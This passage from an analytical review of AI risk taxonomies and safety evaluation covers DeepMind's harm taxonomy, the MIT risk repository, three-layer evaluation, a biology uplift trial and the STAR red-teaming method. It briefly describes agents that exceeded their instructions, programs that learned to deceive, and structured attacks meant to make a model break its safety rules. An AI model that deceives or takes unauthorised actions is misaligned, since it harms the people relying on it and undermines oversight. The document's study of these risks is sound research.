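None of the 21 risks quite covers an agent that does damage by exceeding its instructions. The nearest by subject is help with code for cyber attacks, but that belongs to area IV, which covers harm caused by people who intend it, and an agent can exceed its instructions without anyone intending harm. The risk of leading users to illegal acts requires the user to carry them out. Overreliance comes closer, since Weidinger and colleagues warned that people might give up effective control by trusting a system blindly. An office manager who gives an agent her passwords and stops checking its work fits that description. But in the 2021 account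 the harm still comes from a person acting on a false statement, whereas the agent does the damage directly. Most of the listed risks involve a model producing words that somebody then reads or uses.

As evidence that chatbots might learn to manipulate their users, Weidinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Lewis and colleagues (2017) in which two programs negotiated with each other. The programs learned to deceive although nobody had designed them to, because deception helped them reach their goals. The taxonomy has no separate entry for this general problem, in which a system finds a harmful way to reach an ordinary goal. The 2023 revision comes closer with its category for systems that get around meaningful human control.

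Leaving out superintelligence looks more defensible, since a list for developers of existing models needs a limited scope. But much of the thinking about disobedient systems had come from the literature on superintelligence, and a system can disobey people without outperforming them at everything.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) shows what the taxonomy lacked compared with other lists. It describes a much larger project, a database of 1,725 risks from 74 published lists and frameworks, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland keep up to date. The researchers wanted a common vocabulary because people were using the same word for different problems. "Privacy", for instance, could mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not spy on its citizens.

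They found 43 of the documents through a systematic search that began with 17,288 records, and added 31 that experts recommended. They then sorted the risks in two ways. A causal taxonomy, which grew out of a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether it arises before or after release. A domain taxonomy records the kind of harm and started from the 2022 version of DeepMind's taxonomy. They chose that version because it and its companion papers were among the most cited in their collection, its six areas were unusually comprehensive and appeared in many other lists, and it had already been revised several times.

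In their method, "best fit" framework synthesis, researchers sort new material into an existing scheme and change the scheme where the material does not fit. One author took 100 risks from other documents and compared each with DeepMind's descriptions. He discussed with a colleague the ones that did not fit, changed the categories and sorted another 100. After further changes he sorted the 577 that remained in the database at that stage. The table shows what became of the six areas.

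| DeepMind's area, 2022 | Repository's domain | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | Discrimination and toxicity | Wider entry for toxic content, including child sexual abuse material |
| Information hazards | Privacy and security | One entry for leaks and inferences together; new entry for attacks on AI systems |
| Misinformation harms | Misinformation | New entry for the loss of a shared reality |
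| Malicious uses | Malicious actors and misuse | Wider entry for cyber attacks, covering weapons and mass harm |
| Human-computer interaction harms | Human-computer interaction | New entry for loss of human agency; no separate entry for stereotyped assistants |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | New entries for races between developers and failures of governance |
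| None | AI system safety, failures and limitations | New domain |

The seventh domain includes AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity, the welfare of AI systems and the risks of many systems interacting. Over 75% of the documents discuss something in this domain, but DeepMind's taxonomy omitted it. This was partly because of how the taxonomy was organised. Weidinger and colleagues did discuss opacity, for example, but as something that makes other harms harder to trace rather than as a risk in itself. However, unauthorised action by an agent, which clearly belongs in the new domain, had no place in the old list.

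The other six areas survived, but this is weaker evidence for the taxonomy than it looks. The coders created a new category only when no existing one fit, which favours the starting scheme, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme acts as a "lens". The 74 documents also include DeepMind's own three versions of the taxonomy, which naturally fit it. A single reviewer coded each risk, and nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. The coders also had to put each risk in one category even when it belonged in two, as AI-generated disinformation does. They placed 1,506 of the 1,725 risks, and most of the rest were too vague or were not risks.

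The repository also shows that gaps like the 2021 exclusions are common. The average document covers only eight of the 24 subdomains. About 13% of the risks arise before a system's release and 62% afterwards, so the field generally neglects the harms of building AI. Only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting.

### Priorities and foresight

The taxonomy lists 21 risks without probabilities or any measure of severity, so it does not help a company that can work on only three of them this year decide which to choose. Two examples from the 2021 paper, an assistant with a submissive female persona and a virus aimed at the Panama Canal's computers, appear as equals. The labels do not help much, because they describe the state of the evidence. A company that used them to set priorities would have dealt with the persona first, because it was the "observed" risk of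 the two.

One defence of leaving out probabilities is that the paper was an exercise in foresight and nobody had the data to estimate them in 2021. Researchers then disagreed even about whether a propagandist would save money by using a model instead of hiring writers. Any probability would have been a guess. Listing harms without numbers at least kept the unlikely ones in view, whereas a low guess might have persuaded people to ignore fraud with cloned voices.

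This is a good defence of the 2021 paper as a first step, but it does not fully answer the objection. Weidinger and colleagues also wanted to help organisations make decisions and to make the risks "actionable", and deciding how to spend a limited budget requires some ranking of risks. Counting incidents does not provide that ranking, because the $25 million theft counts about as much as a counterfeit app in the 2024 study.

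The gap remains even though data are now available. Slattery and colleagues report that an outside reviewer urged them to record severity and probability, but they left this for future work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise cautions that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe. Researchers have begun to rank risks, though. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites a June 2026 study that used the Delphi method to prioritise AI risks. In it, 272 experts from several countries answered questions over several rounds and saw one another's views in between. Their rankings are still opinions, as probabilities would have been in 2021, but the experts had several years of incidents to draw on.

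## The argument for evaluating AI systems at three layers

A developer cannot learn from a list of risks whether its own model poses any of them. It has to run tests, and in 2023 most safety tests examined only the model. Weidinger and colleagues argued that year that good results on such tests could never be enough to show that a system was safe. Their argument has four steps:

1. People suffer the harms of AI outside the test, in the places where they use a system or live with its effects.
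2. Whether a model's capability leads to harm depends on the context, meaning who uses the model, for what purpose and under what circumstances.
3. Tests of the model alone leave that context out.
4. Evaluators must therefore also study the people who interact with a system and the wider society in which it operates.

Suppose a model recommends drug doses and gets one in 200 wrong. Testing the model harms nobody, so the error rate is only a proxy for the harm that may follow. In a hospital where a pharmacist checks each prescription, most of the wrong doses never reach a patient. A parent who consults the same model at night about a feverish child has no pharmacist, although the model's error rate is the same. If hospitals come to trust the model enough to employ fewer pharmacists, more of its errors will reach their patients. Neither the error rate nor a study of one careful hospital would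 have predicted this effect.

Most of the argument depends on the claim about context, which applies more to some harms than to others. When a model gives a stranger a woman's home address, much of the harm has happened by the time the answer appears, and a developer can look for this risk in advance by checking what the model has memorised. But when a model gives the wrong dose of a drug, there is no harm until somebody believes it. Weidinger and colleagues call tests of the model critical, but they think such tests give only an early indication of harm.

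### System safety

The claim about context comes from system safety, a branch of engineering. According to MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for US intercontinental missiles. Weidinger and colleagues rely on *Engineering a Safer World* by Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT, for this part of their argument.

Safety engineers traditionally worked out how each component of a machine could fail and treated the sum of those assessments as an assessment of the whole. This method developed in industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly limited conditions. It is much less suitable where people and software can interact in a great many ways.

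Leveson objects that a part can do exactly what its designers required and still contribute to a disaster. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its stated requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably produce its chemicals while leaking poison into the neighbourhood. An operator who ignores the official procedure is unreliable, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is wrong.

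One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999 and lost during its descent. Nobody knows what happened, but Leveson gives the most likely sequence in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*. Each of the three landing legs had a sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might overturn. But the sensors also gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, well above the surface. Engineers knew about this, but the software's written requirements did not describe it. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines at a height of 40 metres. The lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

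Leveson concludes in *Engineering a Safer World* that the legs and the software both performed as specified, and that the fault was in the design of the whole system. This is not quite right about the software, because she mentions in her paper on spacecraft accidents that it was also supposed to guard against premature touchdown signals. Even so, engineers who tested the legs and the software separately could easily have passed both.

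With a language model, the user is one of the interacting parts. In the hospital example, the model presents a wrong dose in the same confident format as a right one, and a nurse follows the ward's rule to give the dose on the screen. The patient gets the wrong dose even though both the model and the nurse behave as the hospital expected.

The comparison is limited, however, because NASA's engineers knew about the false signal and could have written it down, whereas no developer can list everyone who will use a general-purpose chatbot and everything they will ask of it. Studying context is therefore more necessary for AI, but also less likely to be complete. Leveson also wants engineers to prevent accidents by design, which takes more than measurement. According to *System safety engineering* (2014), her method begins with the constraints that a system must never violate. At the Union Carbide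 plant in Bhopal, one such constraint was to keep water away from methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical. The trade magazine Control reports her view that industry should treat safety as a control problem rather than a failure problem. Weidinger and colleagues set out where to measure, but a developer who follows them still has to decide what must never happen and how to prevent it.

### What each layer covers

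The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts in isolation. These parts include the training data, the model, its answers, the filters around it, and the procedures that produced them, such as the rule for combining the opinions of several human raters. Evaluators can ask people to judge the model's answers against set criteria, run a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a clear intended result), or attack the system to find ways to make it misbehave, which is called adversarial testing or red teaming. Benchmarks are easy enough to repeat during training that developers use them to guide their work on a model.

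At this layer, an evaluator could find that the dosing model makes more errors in Polish than in English, an early sign of who might be harmed. She could not find out whether anyone would act on the errors, and she would miss failures that no tester had thought of. Weidinger and colleagues note that new kinds of failure usually appear only when the public starts using a system.

The human interaction layer covers what happens to people when they use a system or see its output. Evaluators want to know whether the system does its job in real use, whom it works badly for, and whether it affects people in unintended ways. These studies always need human participants. Some researchers have proposed using a model to simulate the participants, but Weidinger and colleagues consider that method too new to rely on.

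A behavioural experiment at this layer isolates a cause, for example by showing a warning to only half of the nurses. User research studies a particular product, perhaps through interviews or by watching people work with it on a ward. Passive monitoring uses records of what people do with a system. In one such study, people practised the board game Go with an AI teacher, and the researchers found changes in their skill and style of play that lasted beyond the sessions.

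A laboratory experiment may give a different result from one on a busy hospital ward, and monitoring rarely shows what caused a change. Studies at this layer are also usually small. If a chatbot made one user in 5,000 seriously more isolated, an experiment with 300 people would probably not detect it, but among 100 million users it would affect 20,000.

The systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment, as well as on smaller systems such as a single hospital or police force. Some of these effects appear only when many people use a system. One novelist who takes plot ideas from a chatbot has little effect on literature, but if most novelists use the same chatbot, their plots may become similar. Evaluators can study these effects by releasing a system in stages, running a pilot in one institution, or doing impact assessments before or after release.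 They can also forecast effects, often from what a similar technology did earlier.

These methods give less certain answers. Suppose ten illustrators use an image generator in a pilot, finish more commissions and earn more. If every illustrator in the country had the same tool, fees might fall and the gain might disappear. An assessment after release has to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in the same years, and it may come too late to prevent the harm. Forecasts depend on assumptions that people can dispute. An economist who shows that a model can do half of a translator's tasks still doesn't know whether the translator will become more productive or lose her job.

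### Order and responsibility

The layers are usually numbered from one to three, but Weidinger and colleagues say the order does not reflect importance or timing. Evaluators can work on all three at once, starting before a system is released, by inspecting its training data, studying why people believe advice from machines, and measuring how a comparable technology affected employment.

The boundaries between the layers are also gradual. When a tester tries to get dangerous instructions out of a model, she is testing its capability. The difficulty she has is also evidence about the human interaction layer, because a malicious user would face the same difficulty.

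Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, later put the layers in historical order, matching capability tests to the period before the 1990s, human interaction to the years that followed, and systemic impact to the time since the launch of ChatGPT. This may fairly describe what researchers cared about in each period, but a developer who took it as a plan of work might put off systemic questions until after release. Weidinger and colleagues warn against evaluating late, since hazards generally cost much more to fix as a system ages. They recommend repeating evaluation throughout a system's life because early evaluation is less accurate.

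The framework divides responsibility for evaluation according to who is best placed to do it. Model developers have the main responsibility for testing capabilities, because they know the most about the model and have the most control over it. Companies that build products with the model are best placed to study human interaction, since they can see how their customers use it. Governments, civic groups and other outsiders are often best placed to study systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge of fields such as public health or finance. Governments also have a duty to protect the public over the long term. All of these groups have some responsibility at each layer, and there are good reasons for independent auditors to test capabilities too.

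In practice, this division gives responsibility for evaluating systemic impact to bodies that lack much of the evidence. A ministry that wants to know whether chatbots are changing how teenagers learn will need the companies' records of how teenagers use them. Weidinger and colleagues recognise that this data puts product developers in a key position to study systemic impact. Often one company builds both the model and the product, so it is responsible for two layers and holds much of the evidence for the third.

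### A test on biological knowledge

Biological knowledge is a hard case for the claim that context decides whether a capability causes harm, since many people would consider a model that can explain how to make a virus dangerous in any context. Weidinger and colleagues use dangerous information as an example of how to measure one risk at all three layers. At the capability layer, evaluators check whether the model produces harmful biological information. At the human interaction layer, they can measure how hard it is for people to use that information for harm. At the systemic layer, they can model how a new biological hazard might be distributed.

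For a long time there was little evidence about the difficulty people have, because the few hands-on laboratory studies were short or had ten participants at most. In February 2026, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published a much larger one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

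For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus used was not known to cause disease. The participants had to learn to measure tiny volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure RNA. Both groups received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no other instruction. They had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

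The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days earlier.

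So few people finished that the researchers added an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If ten novices in 100 would succeed without a model, about 14 would succeed with one, but the number could plausibly be as low as seven or as high as 26. The researchers put the probability that the models helped at all at 85.5%. The models' users also got further through the work, completing 21 of the 22 tracked steps at a higher rate than people without a model.

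The main result is therefore weak evidence that the models did not help. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of people would finish without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, because so few finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

To guard against bias, the researchers registered the trial's main measure in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a participant belonged to. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, had a representative on the advisory board. The researchers consulted the funders about the design but gave them no authority over it.

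The result is a reason to be careful about inferring danger from capability scores. Leading models had outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) forecast that 27% of participants would finish with help from models and 12% without it. Both figures were too high, and the expected gap did not appear.

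Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer, whereas experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language. Participants with and without the models both rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because people learn laboratory skills better by watching someone than by reading. Those with the models used them in very different ways, and 40% never uploaded a picture for analysis. But heavier users did no better at growing cells. All this supports the claim that the user and the setting matter.

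Another finding supports the argument less well. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A broader benchmark could have revealed these model failures without volunteers. Some of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results thus came from the context the benchmarks left out, and some from their testing too little of what the work required. The trial was not designed to measure how much each contributed.

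The results apply to novices who used the models of mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst-case estimate. A trained biologist might notice a wrong sequence, correct it and benefit much more from the same model. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would be obstacles for a real novice and which a model might help with.

### Objections

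Some capabilities may justify restriction in any context. If a model could reliably guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, measuring what proportion of users succeeded would be pointless, because one would be enough. Leveson herself gives this objection some support in *Engineering a Safer World*, where she writes that the surest protection against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb is not to build one.

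The best reply to this objection is that it already relies on judgements about context. It assumes that among millions of users there is someone who wants to start a pandemic, that this person can get the materials, and that doctors could not contain the outbreak in time. Those are claims about human interaction and systemic impact, and they are plausible enough that a developer should act on them without waiting for a trial. The three-layer framework allows this, because no layer depends on another, and Weidinger and colleagues include delaying or stopping a release among the possible responses to a risk.

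Under this reply, the outer layers still add little to the decision when a capability is this dangerous. They could even do harm if a company treated a weak result as permission to release. The biology trial would be a poor reason to lift a restriction, because its results don't rule out that the model doubles a novice's chance of success. But few capabilities are so clear-cut. The same knowledge of viruses helps students and vaccine researchers, so restricting it would hinder them, and a developer needs evidence about how people use it to judge whether the restriction is justified.

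A more practical objection is that studies at the outer layers are slow and expensive, while new models appear every few months. The biology trial, for example, took more than 20,000 hours of paid participants' time. During its eight weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models, which the researchers had to add partway through. The results appeared six months after the last session.

Testing models alone can be expensive too. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, report that a single run of HELM, a set of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones. Some findings about people also stay useful for longer than any model. If an experiment shows that nurses check a suggested dose less carefully when they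 are tired, that will probably still be true when the hospital replaces its model.

The stronger part of the reply is that evaluators can use slow studies to improve fast ones. The 2025 paper gives the example of a model that writes code. Benchmarks show that the code works, but monitoring after release might show that users often misunderstand and misapply it. Developers could then add a quick test of how easy the code is to read and run it on every later model. Medicine also combines early trials with later monitoring. Reports to a public database in the United States helped reveal that some people developed myocarditis, or heart inflammation, after a COVID-19 vaccine. The authorities then issued a warning and changed the dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

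This works less well for AI than for medicine, because a vaccine stays the same while doctors collect reports about it, but a developer may replace a model before enough reports arrive. A quick test based on the old model's failures may then miss the new model's. Slow studies are most useful for problems that recur from one model to the next.

The framework is harder to apply to agents that act alone. An agent that pays a company's invoices overnight may have no user for most of that time, so there is no conversation to study, and the agents that took unauthorised actions in 2026 did the damage themselves. One reply is that people are nearly always involved. A clerk gave the agent access to the bank account, a manager is supposed to read its report in the morning, and a supplier may not get paid. The human interaction layer covers both users and people exposed to a system's output, so it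 includes the supplier as well as the clerk. An evaluator could test whether the manager notices a wrong payment in time to cancel it.

This reply only partly succeeds, because much of the context that determines whether an agent does harm is technical, such as which passwords the agent has, which programs it can run, whether the bank's software blocks unusual payments, and which other agents it exchanges messages with. Weidinger and colleagues define the outer layers by people and institutions, and studies of human interaction always need human participants. A test that puts an agent in a realistic copy of the company's computer system, with no people involved, would therefore count as a capability test even though it adds a lot of context.

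Leveson's original idea doesn't have this gap, because the interacting parts she describes can be mechanical, digital, human or social. An evaluator could therefore extend the framework by treating the agent's software and permissions as context too. The evaluator could first run the agent in the copied system to see which wrong payments it makes, then show those payments to the company's managers to see which ones they catch.

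## Turning a harm into a measurement

An evaluator who wants to know whether managers catch an agent's wrong payments has to decide what to count. She could count the payments they miss, the money the company loses or the hours they spend checking, and each might lead her to a different conclusion. Weidinger and colleagues call this choice operationalisation. Most harms in the taxonomy require it, because concepts such as misinformation and bias cannot be measured directly.

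### Four steps and the judgements in them

The four steps in testing for a particular harm are choosing the harm, operationalising it, measuring it and judging the result. Weidinger and colleagues say that each step involves a value judgement as well as technical work.

A company that tests an image generator for bias has put that harm ahead of others, such as the generator's electricity use. It also has to decide which groups to examine, because a test of how the generator depicts women will not show how it depicts disabled people.

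To operationalise bias, the company asks the generator for 100 pictures of nurses, counts the women and compares the count with a target. Most nurses are women, so a company that wants its pictures to match the profession might hope for about 90. A company that does not want to discourage boys from nursing might prefer 50. The two companies could run the same test on the same generator and disagree about whether it is biased.

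Combining different kinds of error into one score also requires deciding how much each kind counts. Imagine that two filters for hateful pictures check the same 10,000 pictures. Filter A misses 50 hateful pictures and wrongly blocks 200 harmless ones. Filter B misses 100 and wrongly blocks 50. B makes fewer mistakes, 150 against 250. But if the company thinks missing a hateful picture is five times as bad as blocking a harmless one, A is better, with a score of 450 against B's 550. Any combined score contains a weighting like this, even if nobody chose it deliberately.

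The measurement often depends on annotators, the people who label data for AI developers. Someone has to look at the 100 pictures and decide which show women. According to research that Weidinger and colleagues cite, annotators tend to be young, educated, female and white, and their identities affect their ratings. Annotators paid per task have a reason to rush, and some now use AI to do the labelling. Weidinger and colleagues recommend paying them for their time instead, and publishing who the annotators were.

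Finally, the company has to decide whether the result is good enough. A rate of factual errors tolerable in a tool for writing fiction may be unacceptable in a news app, because readers assume news is true. Weidinger and colleagues think such thresholds are legitimate only if they come from suitable institutions or processes, such as expert groups, democratic bodies or fair deliberation that includes the people affected. They leave the choice of thresholds to those bodies.

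An evaluator may also decide not to measure a harm. To test whether a chatbot serves gay and straight users equally well, she would have to ask users about their sexuality or guess it. A list of the answers could endanger people if it leaked, and sorting people into fixed categories may misdescribe them. Weidinger and colleagues accept that some harms will go unmeasured for these reasons.

### Validity

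Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Blodgett and colleagues (2021), whose work the 2023 paper cites, found a clear validity problem in a test of harmful stereotyping. The test checked whether a language model associated certain pairs of words. Some of the pairs were harmful stereotypes, but others were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon".

An invented example shows what this does to a score. A test contains 60 pairs that are harmful stereotypes and 40 that are harmless associations, and a model with no leanings would choose the associated word half the time. One model chooses it for 30 of the harmful pairs and 36 of the harmless ones, for a score of 66%. Another chooses it for 45 of the harmful pairs and 20 of the harmless ones, for a score of 65%. The scores are almost the same, but only the second model prefers harmful stereotypes. The first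 model's developer could lower its score to 50% without making anyone safer, by training it not to favor harmless associations such as Norwegians with salmon.

Weidinger and colleagues treat this as a failure of internal validity, meaning that the test does not accurately capture the harm it is supposed to measure. Psychologists would usually call it a failure of construct validity, and use "internal validity" for whether an experiment has isolated a cause.

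External validity is whether a result holds in new situations. Programs that detect hate speech are usually trained on exchanges between two people, often on social media, but hatred can take a different form in a conversation with a chatbot. A detector that is valid for social media might catch a chatbot's insults but miss a polite reply that helps a user justify his contempt for his neighbours.

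To reduce such failures, Weidinger and colleagues recommend that evaluators base their definitions on research and expert advice, invite people with different perspectives to criticise them, publish each test's limits, and compare several tests of the same harm. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021) compared tests for bias and found that measures taken inside a model did not correlate with bias in the applications built on it, so a developer who had checked only the model could have misjudged the product.

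Even a valid test can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If developers run the same stereotype test every week while training a model, they will tend to adjust the model until it passes, whether or not its other answers improve. Weidinger and colleagues therefore want separate tests for reassuring the public, and want evaluators to keep these tests secret from the developers.

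### Misinformation at three layers

The 2023 paper applies the whole method to misinformation. In one of its examples, from May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion at the Pentagon circulated on Twitter. Several news outlets reported the explosion as real, and the US stock market fell briefly.

At the capability layer, the usual measure is factuality, or how often a system's statements are true. TruthfulQA, for example, measures how often a model answers open-ended questions with falsehoods it has learned from human writing. Other tests compare a model's statements with Wikipedia, or ask people whether the source it cites supports them. The last method doesn't assess the source's quality, so a model could do well by accurately quoting an unreliable source. All these tests need a settled answer to compare against, which is hard to find for political disputes or a new disease.

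A factuality test would have been little use against the Pentagon picture because it contained no statement to check. Whether content is false is also a poor predictor of whether it will cause harm. A video of a cat scuba diving is false but unlikely to mislead anyone, while a real photograph with a false caption can mislead many people.

Weidinger and colleagues therefore suggest measuring credibility as well. Automatic scores already measure how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, but critics have found that one of them, FID, matches people's judgements of quality poorly. They also suggest scoring relevance to society, since a fake explosion at the Pentagon matters more than one at an unnamed warehouse. Because relevance is hard to define and varies from place to place, they would ask fact-checkers and journalists to draw up the criteria.

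Evaluation at the human interaction layer can test whether people believe the picture. Researchers can show people real and generated pictures and count how many they judge correctly. They need to include the real ones because misinformation also does harm by making people doubt the truth. Suppose viewers see 100 generated pictures and 100 real ones, and believe 60 of the generated ones and 90 of the real ones. After a warning about AI, they believe 30 of the generated ones and 60 of the real ones. Researchers who showed them only generated pictures would conclude that the warning had halved the deception. But the viewers judged 130 pictures correctly both times, and had only become more suspicious of all pictures.

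Labels can have a similar side effect. Some research has found that when a platform marks certain items as false, people find the unmarked ones more believable. If a platform labelled the generated pictures it detected, people might be more likely to believe the ones it missed. Weidinger and colleagues want researchers to test whether this happens with generative AI.

Experiments of this kind miss some of what happens outside the laboratory. A participant may see a picture once, while a Twitter user may get it from five friends in an hour, and repeated exposure increases belief in misinformation. A typical sample of volunteers is also unlikely to include news editors, through whom the Pentagon picture did much of its damage.

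At the systemic impact layer, researchers can track public trust in the news, or estimate how much of what people read and watch is synthetic. Allen and colleagues (2020) measured the prevalence of fake news in the United States from nationally representative samples of what people viewed on phones, computers and television. Weidinger and colleagues suggest extending that approach to AI-generated material. Comparing places can help isolate the effect of AI. For example, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2023) compared activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, between places with different levels of access to ChatGPT.

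Each of these measures has limits. Trust in the news can fall because of a scandal unrelated to AI, and an annual survey would probably miss a panic that lasted half an hour. A count of synthetic material depends on detection tools, which often do badly on languages other than English and on compressed or resized images, which are common on social media. The count could therefore be too low for the material that spreads most.

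The case study gathers measures that other researchers had used separately, and Weidinger and colleagues did not apply all of them to one system. They want evaluators to integrate results from all three layers, but offer no rule for weighing one against another. Those results could conflict if, for example, a model made fewer factual errors than another but deceived people more often because its errors were more plausible.

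### How many tests existed

Weidinger and colleagues surveyed every evaluation of generative AI for social and ethical harms that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. They included academic papers and online reports that met two conditions. The work had to contain an evaluation, meaning either a set of inputs with a way to score the answers or the use of a method such as adversarial testing. It also had to report the results of applying that evaluation to a generative system. For each evaluation, they recorded the harm, the layer, and whether the system produced text, images, audio or video.

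A year later, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, published a version based on a more systematic search. They searched academic databases, AI policy organisations' websites and major models' technical documents, followed citations, and invited submissions through a public form. They found more than 200 tests published in English between January 2018 and 15 December 2023.

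| | Survey to 10 October 2023 | Survey to 15 December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of representation harms | 83, of which 60 covered text only | 95, including toxicity |
| Share of these that linked binary gender with occupation | 17% | 23% |
| Tests of audio output | 4 | 4 |
| Tests of video output | 0 | 0 |
| Areas with the most pronounced shortage | Information and safety; human autonomy and integrity; socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use; human autonomy and integrity; socioeconomic and environmental |

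In the first survey, 75% of the tests concerned text output. The two surveys' cut-off dates are only nine weeks apart, so the extra tests of representation in the second probably come more from its wider search than from new work.

In their 2025 paper on evaluation science, Weidinger and colleagues report that less than 6% of the tests in the second survey covered human interaction and less than 10% covered broader context. At least 84% therefore examined the model alone, and only about a dozen tests examined people using it. Rauh and colleagues found that tests that went beyond the model were more common for human autonomy and for socioeconomic and environmental harms, which are hard to study in any other way.

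The counts include no video tests, although researchers had built tools to detect harm in videos, such as religious hatred on YouTube. The rules excluded these tools because researchers had not applied them to generated video. An area with many tests can also have gaps. Rauh and colleagues found 95 tests of representation and toxicity, but little on age, disability, religion, nationality or social class.

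The history of two tests, Winogender and WinoBias, helps explain the concentration on gender and jobs. Their designers wanted to check how well programs worked out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse spoke to the surgeon because she was worried", a program might assume that "she" is the nurse only because it associates nursing with women. The tests were narrow, which suited that purpose, but developers later used them as general measures of social bias in language models, and OpenAI drew on them to check DALL-E 2, an image generator.

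Rauh and colleagues suggest some quick ways to fill the gaps and describe the drawbacks of each. A developer can turn speech into text and run existing text tests on it, but the transcript loses sarcasm and cannot show that a voice imitates a real person. A language model can write test questions or grade another model's answers much faster than people can, but if both models come from the same family, the grader may share the weaknesses of the model it is grading. None of these methods helps much with the shortage of studies of people and society. To address that, Rauh and colleagues want AI companies to hire or fund researchers from fields with established methods, such as ethnography and behavioural science.

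Later evidence suggests that the gaps have narrowed in places but not closed. According to the 2025 paper, there is more work on tests that involve several turns of conversation or material from real users, but large gaps remain. Its authors wanted more long-term studies of people who use a personalised system repeatedly, and they still relied on the December 2023 shares. The biology trial of February 2026 was a substantial study of human interaction, but it covered only one kind of dangerous knowledge.

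Newer kinds of system have brought new shortages of tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systematic tests of how reliably AI agents work are limited and lack common standards, and some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. Efforts to improve this include tests by the US standards agency NIST of whether attackers can hijack an agent. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, warned in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good tests exist and underestimate how long they take to build. These expert judgements about particular kinds of test make it unlikely that the overall problem has gone away, but they cannot show how far the proportions have moved since 2023.

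### STAR

*STAR*, or "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming" (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), aims to improve adversarial testing, also called red teaming. Testers who can attack however they like tend to return to familiar or easy weaknesses, so even thousands of attacks may leave whole areas untested. Many teams have also consisted mainly of white, heterosexual people without disabilities, who may not think of attacks that would occur to others.

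STAR gives each tester instructions that a program assembles from a template. The instructions specify which rule from the company's safety policy the tester should try to make the model break, how aggressive to be, and what use to imitate, such as searching for information. The tester then picks a topic. If the rule concerns hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also name a group to target, by race, gender or both. Because the program fills in the template at random, the company can spread attacks over many combinations and later check which ones led to failures.

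In January 2024, 225 people used these instructions to attack a proprietary model in 8,360 written conversations, which averaged about 16 turns. In separate tasks, annotators judged whether the model had broken the rule. Doctors and other medical professionals judged medical conversations, and fact-checkers judged those on public affairs. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group judged the conversation. Weidinger and colleagues treat lived experience as a kind of expertise, and argue that the people a remark demeans have a stronger claim than others to say whether it is offensive.

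To test whether this matching helped, they also gave some conversations to annotators from outside the targeted group. Members alone judged 59% of the conversations about hate speech and stereotypes, outsiders alone judged 24%, and both judged the rest. They report that matching produced more sensitive annotations. This supports matching if the aim is to find remarks that members object to and others overlook. But more sensitive annotations may not be more accurate, and no independent answer exists to check either group against. The match is also rough, since two women of the same race can differ in age, class, religion and politics.

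Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings. A majority vote would have hidden the minority's reasons, and leaving the disagreement unresolved would not have given a company the clear safety recommendation it needs.

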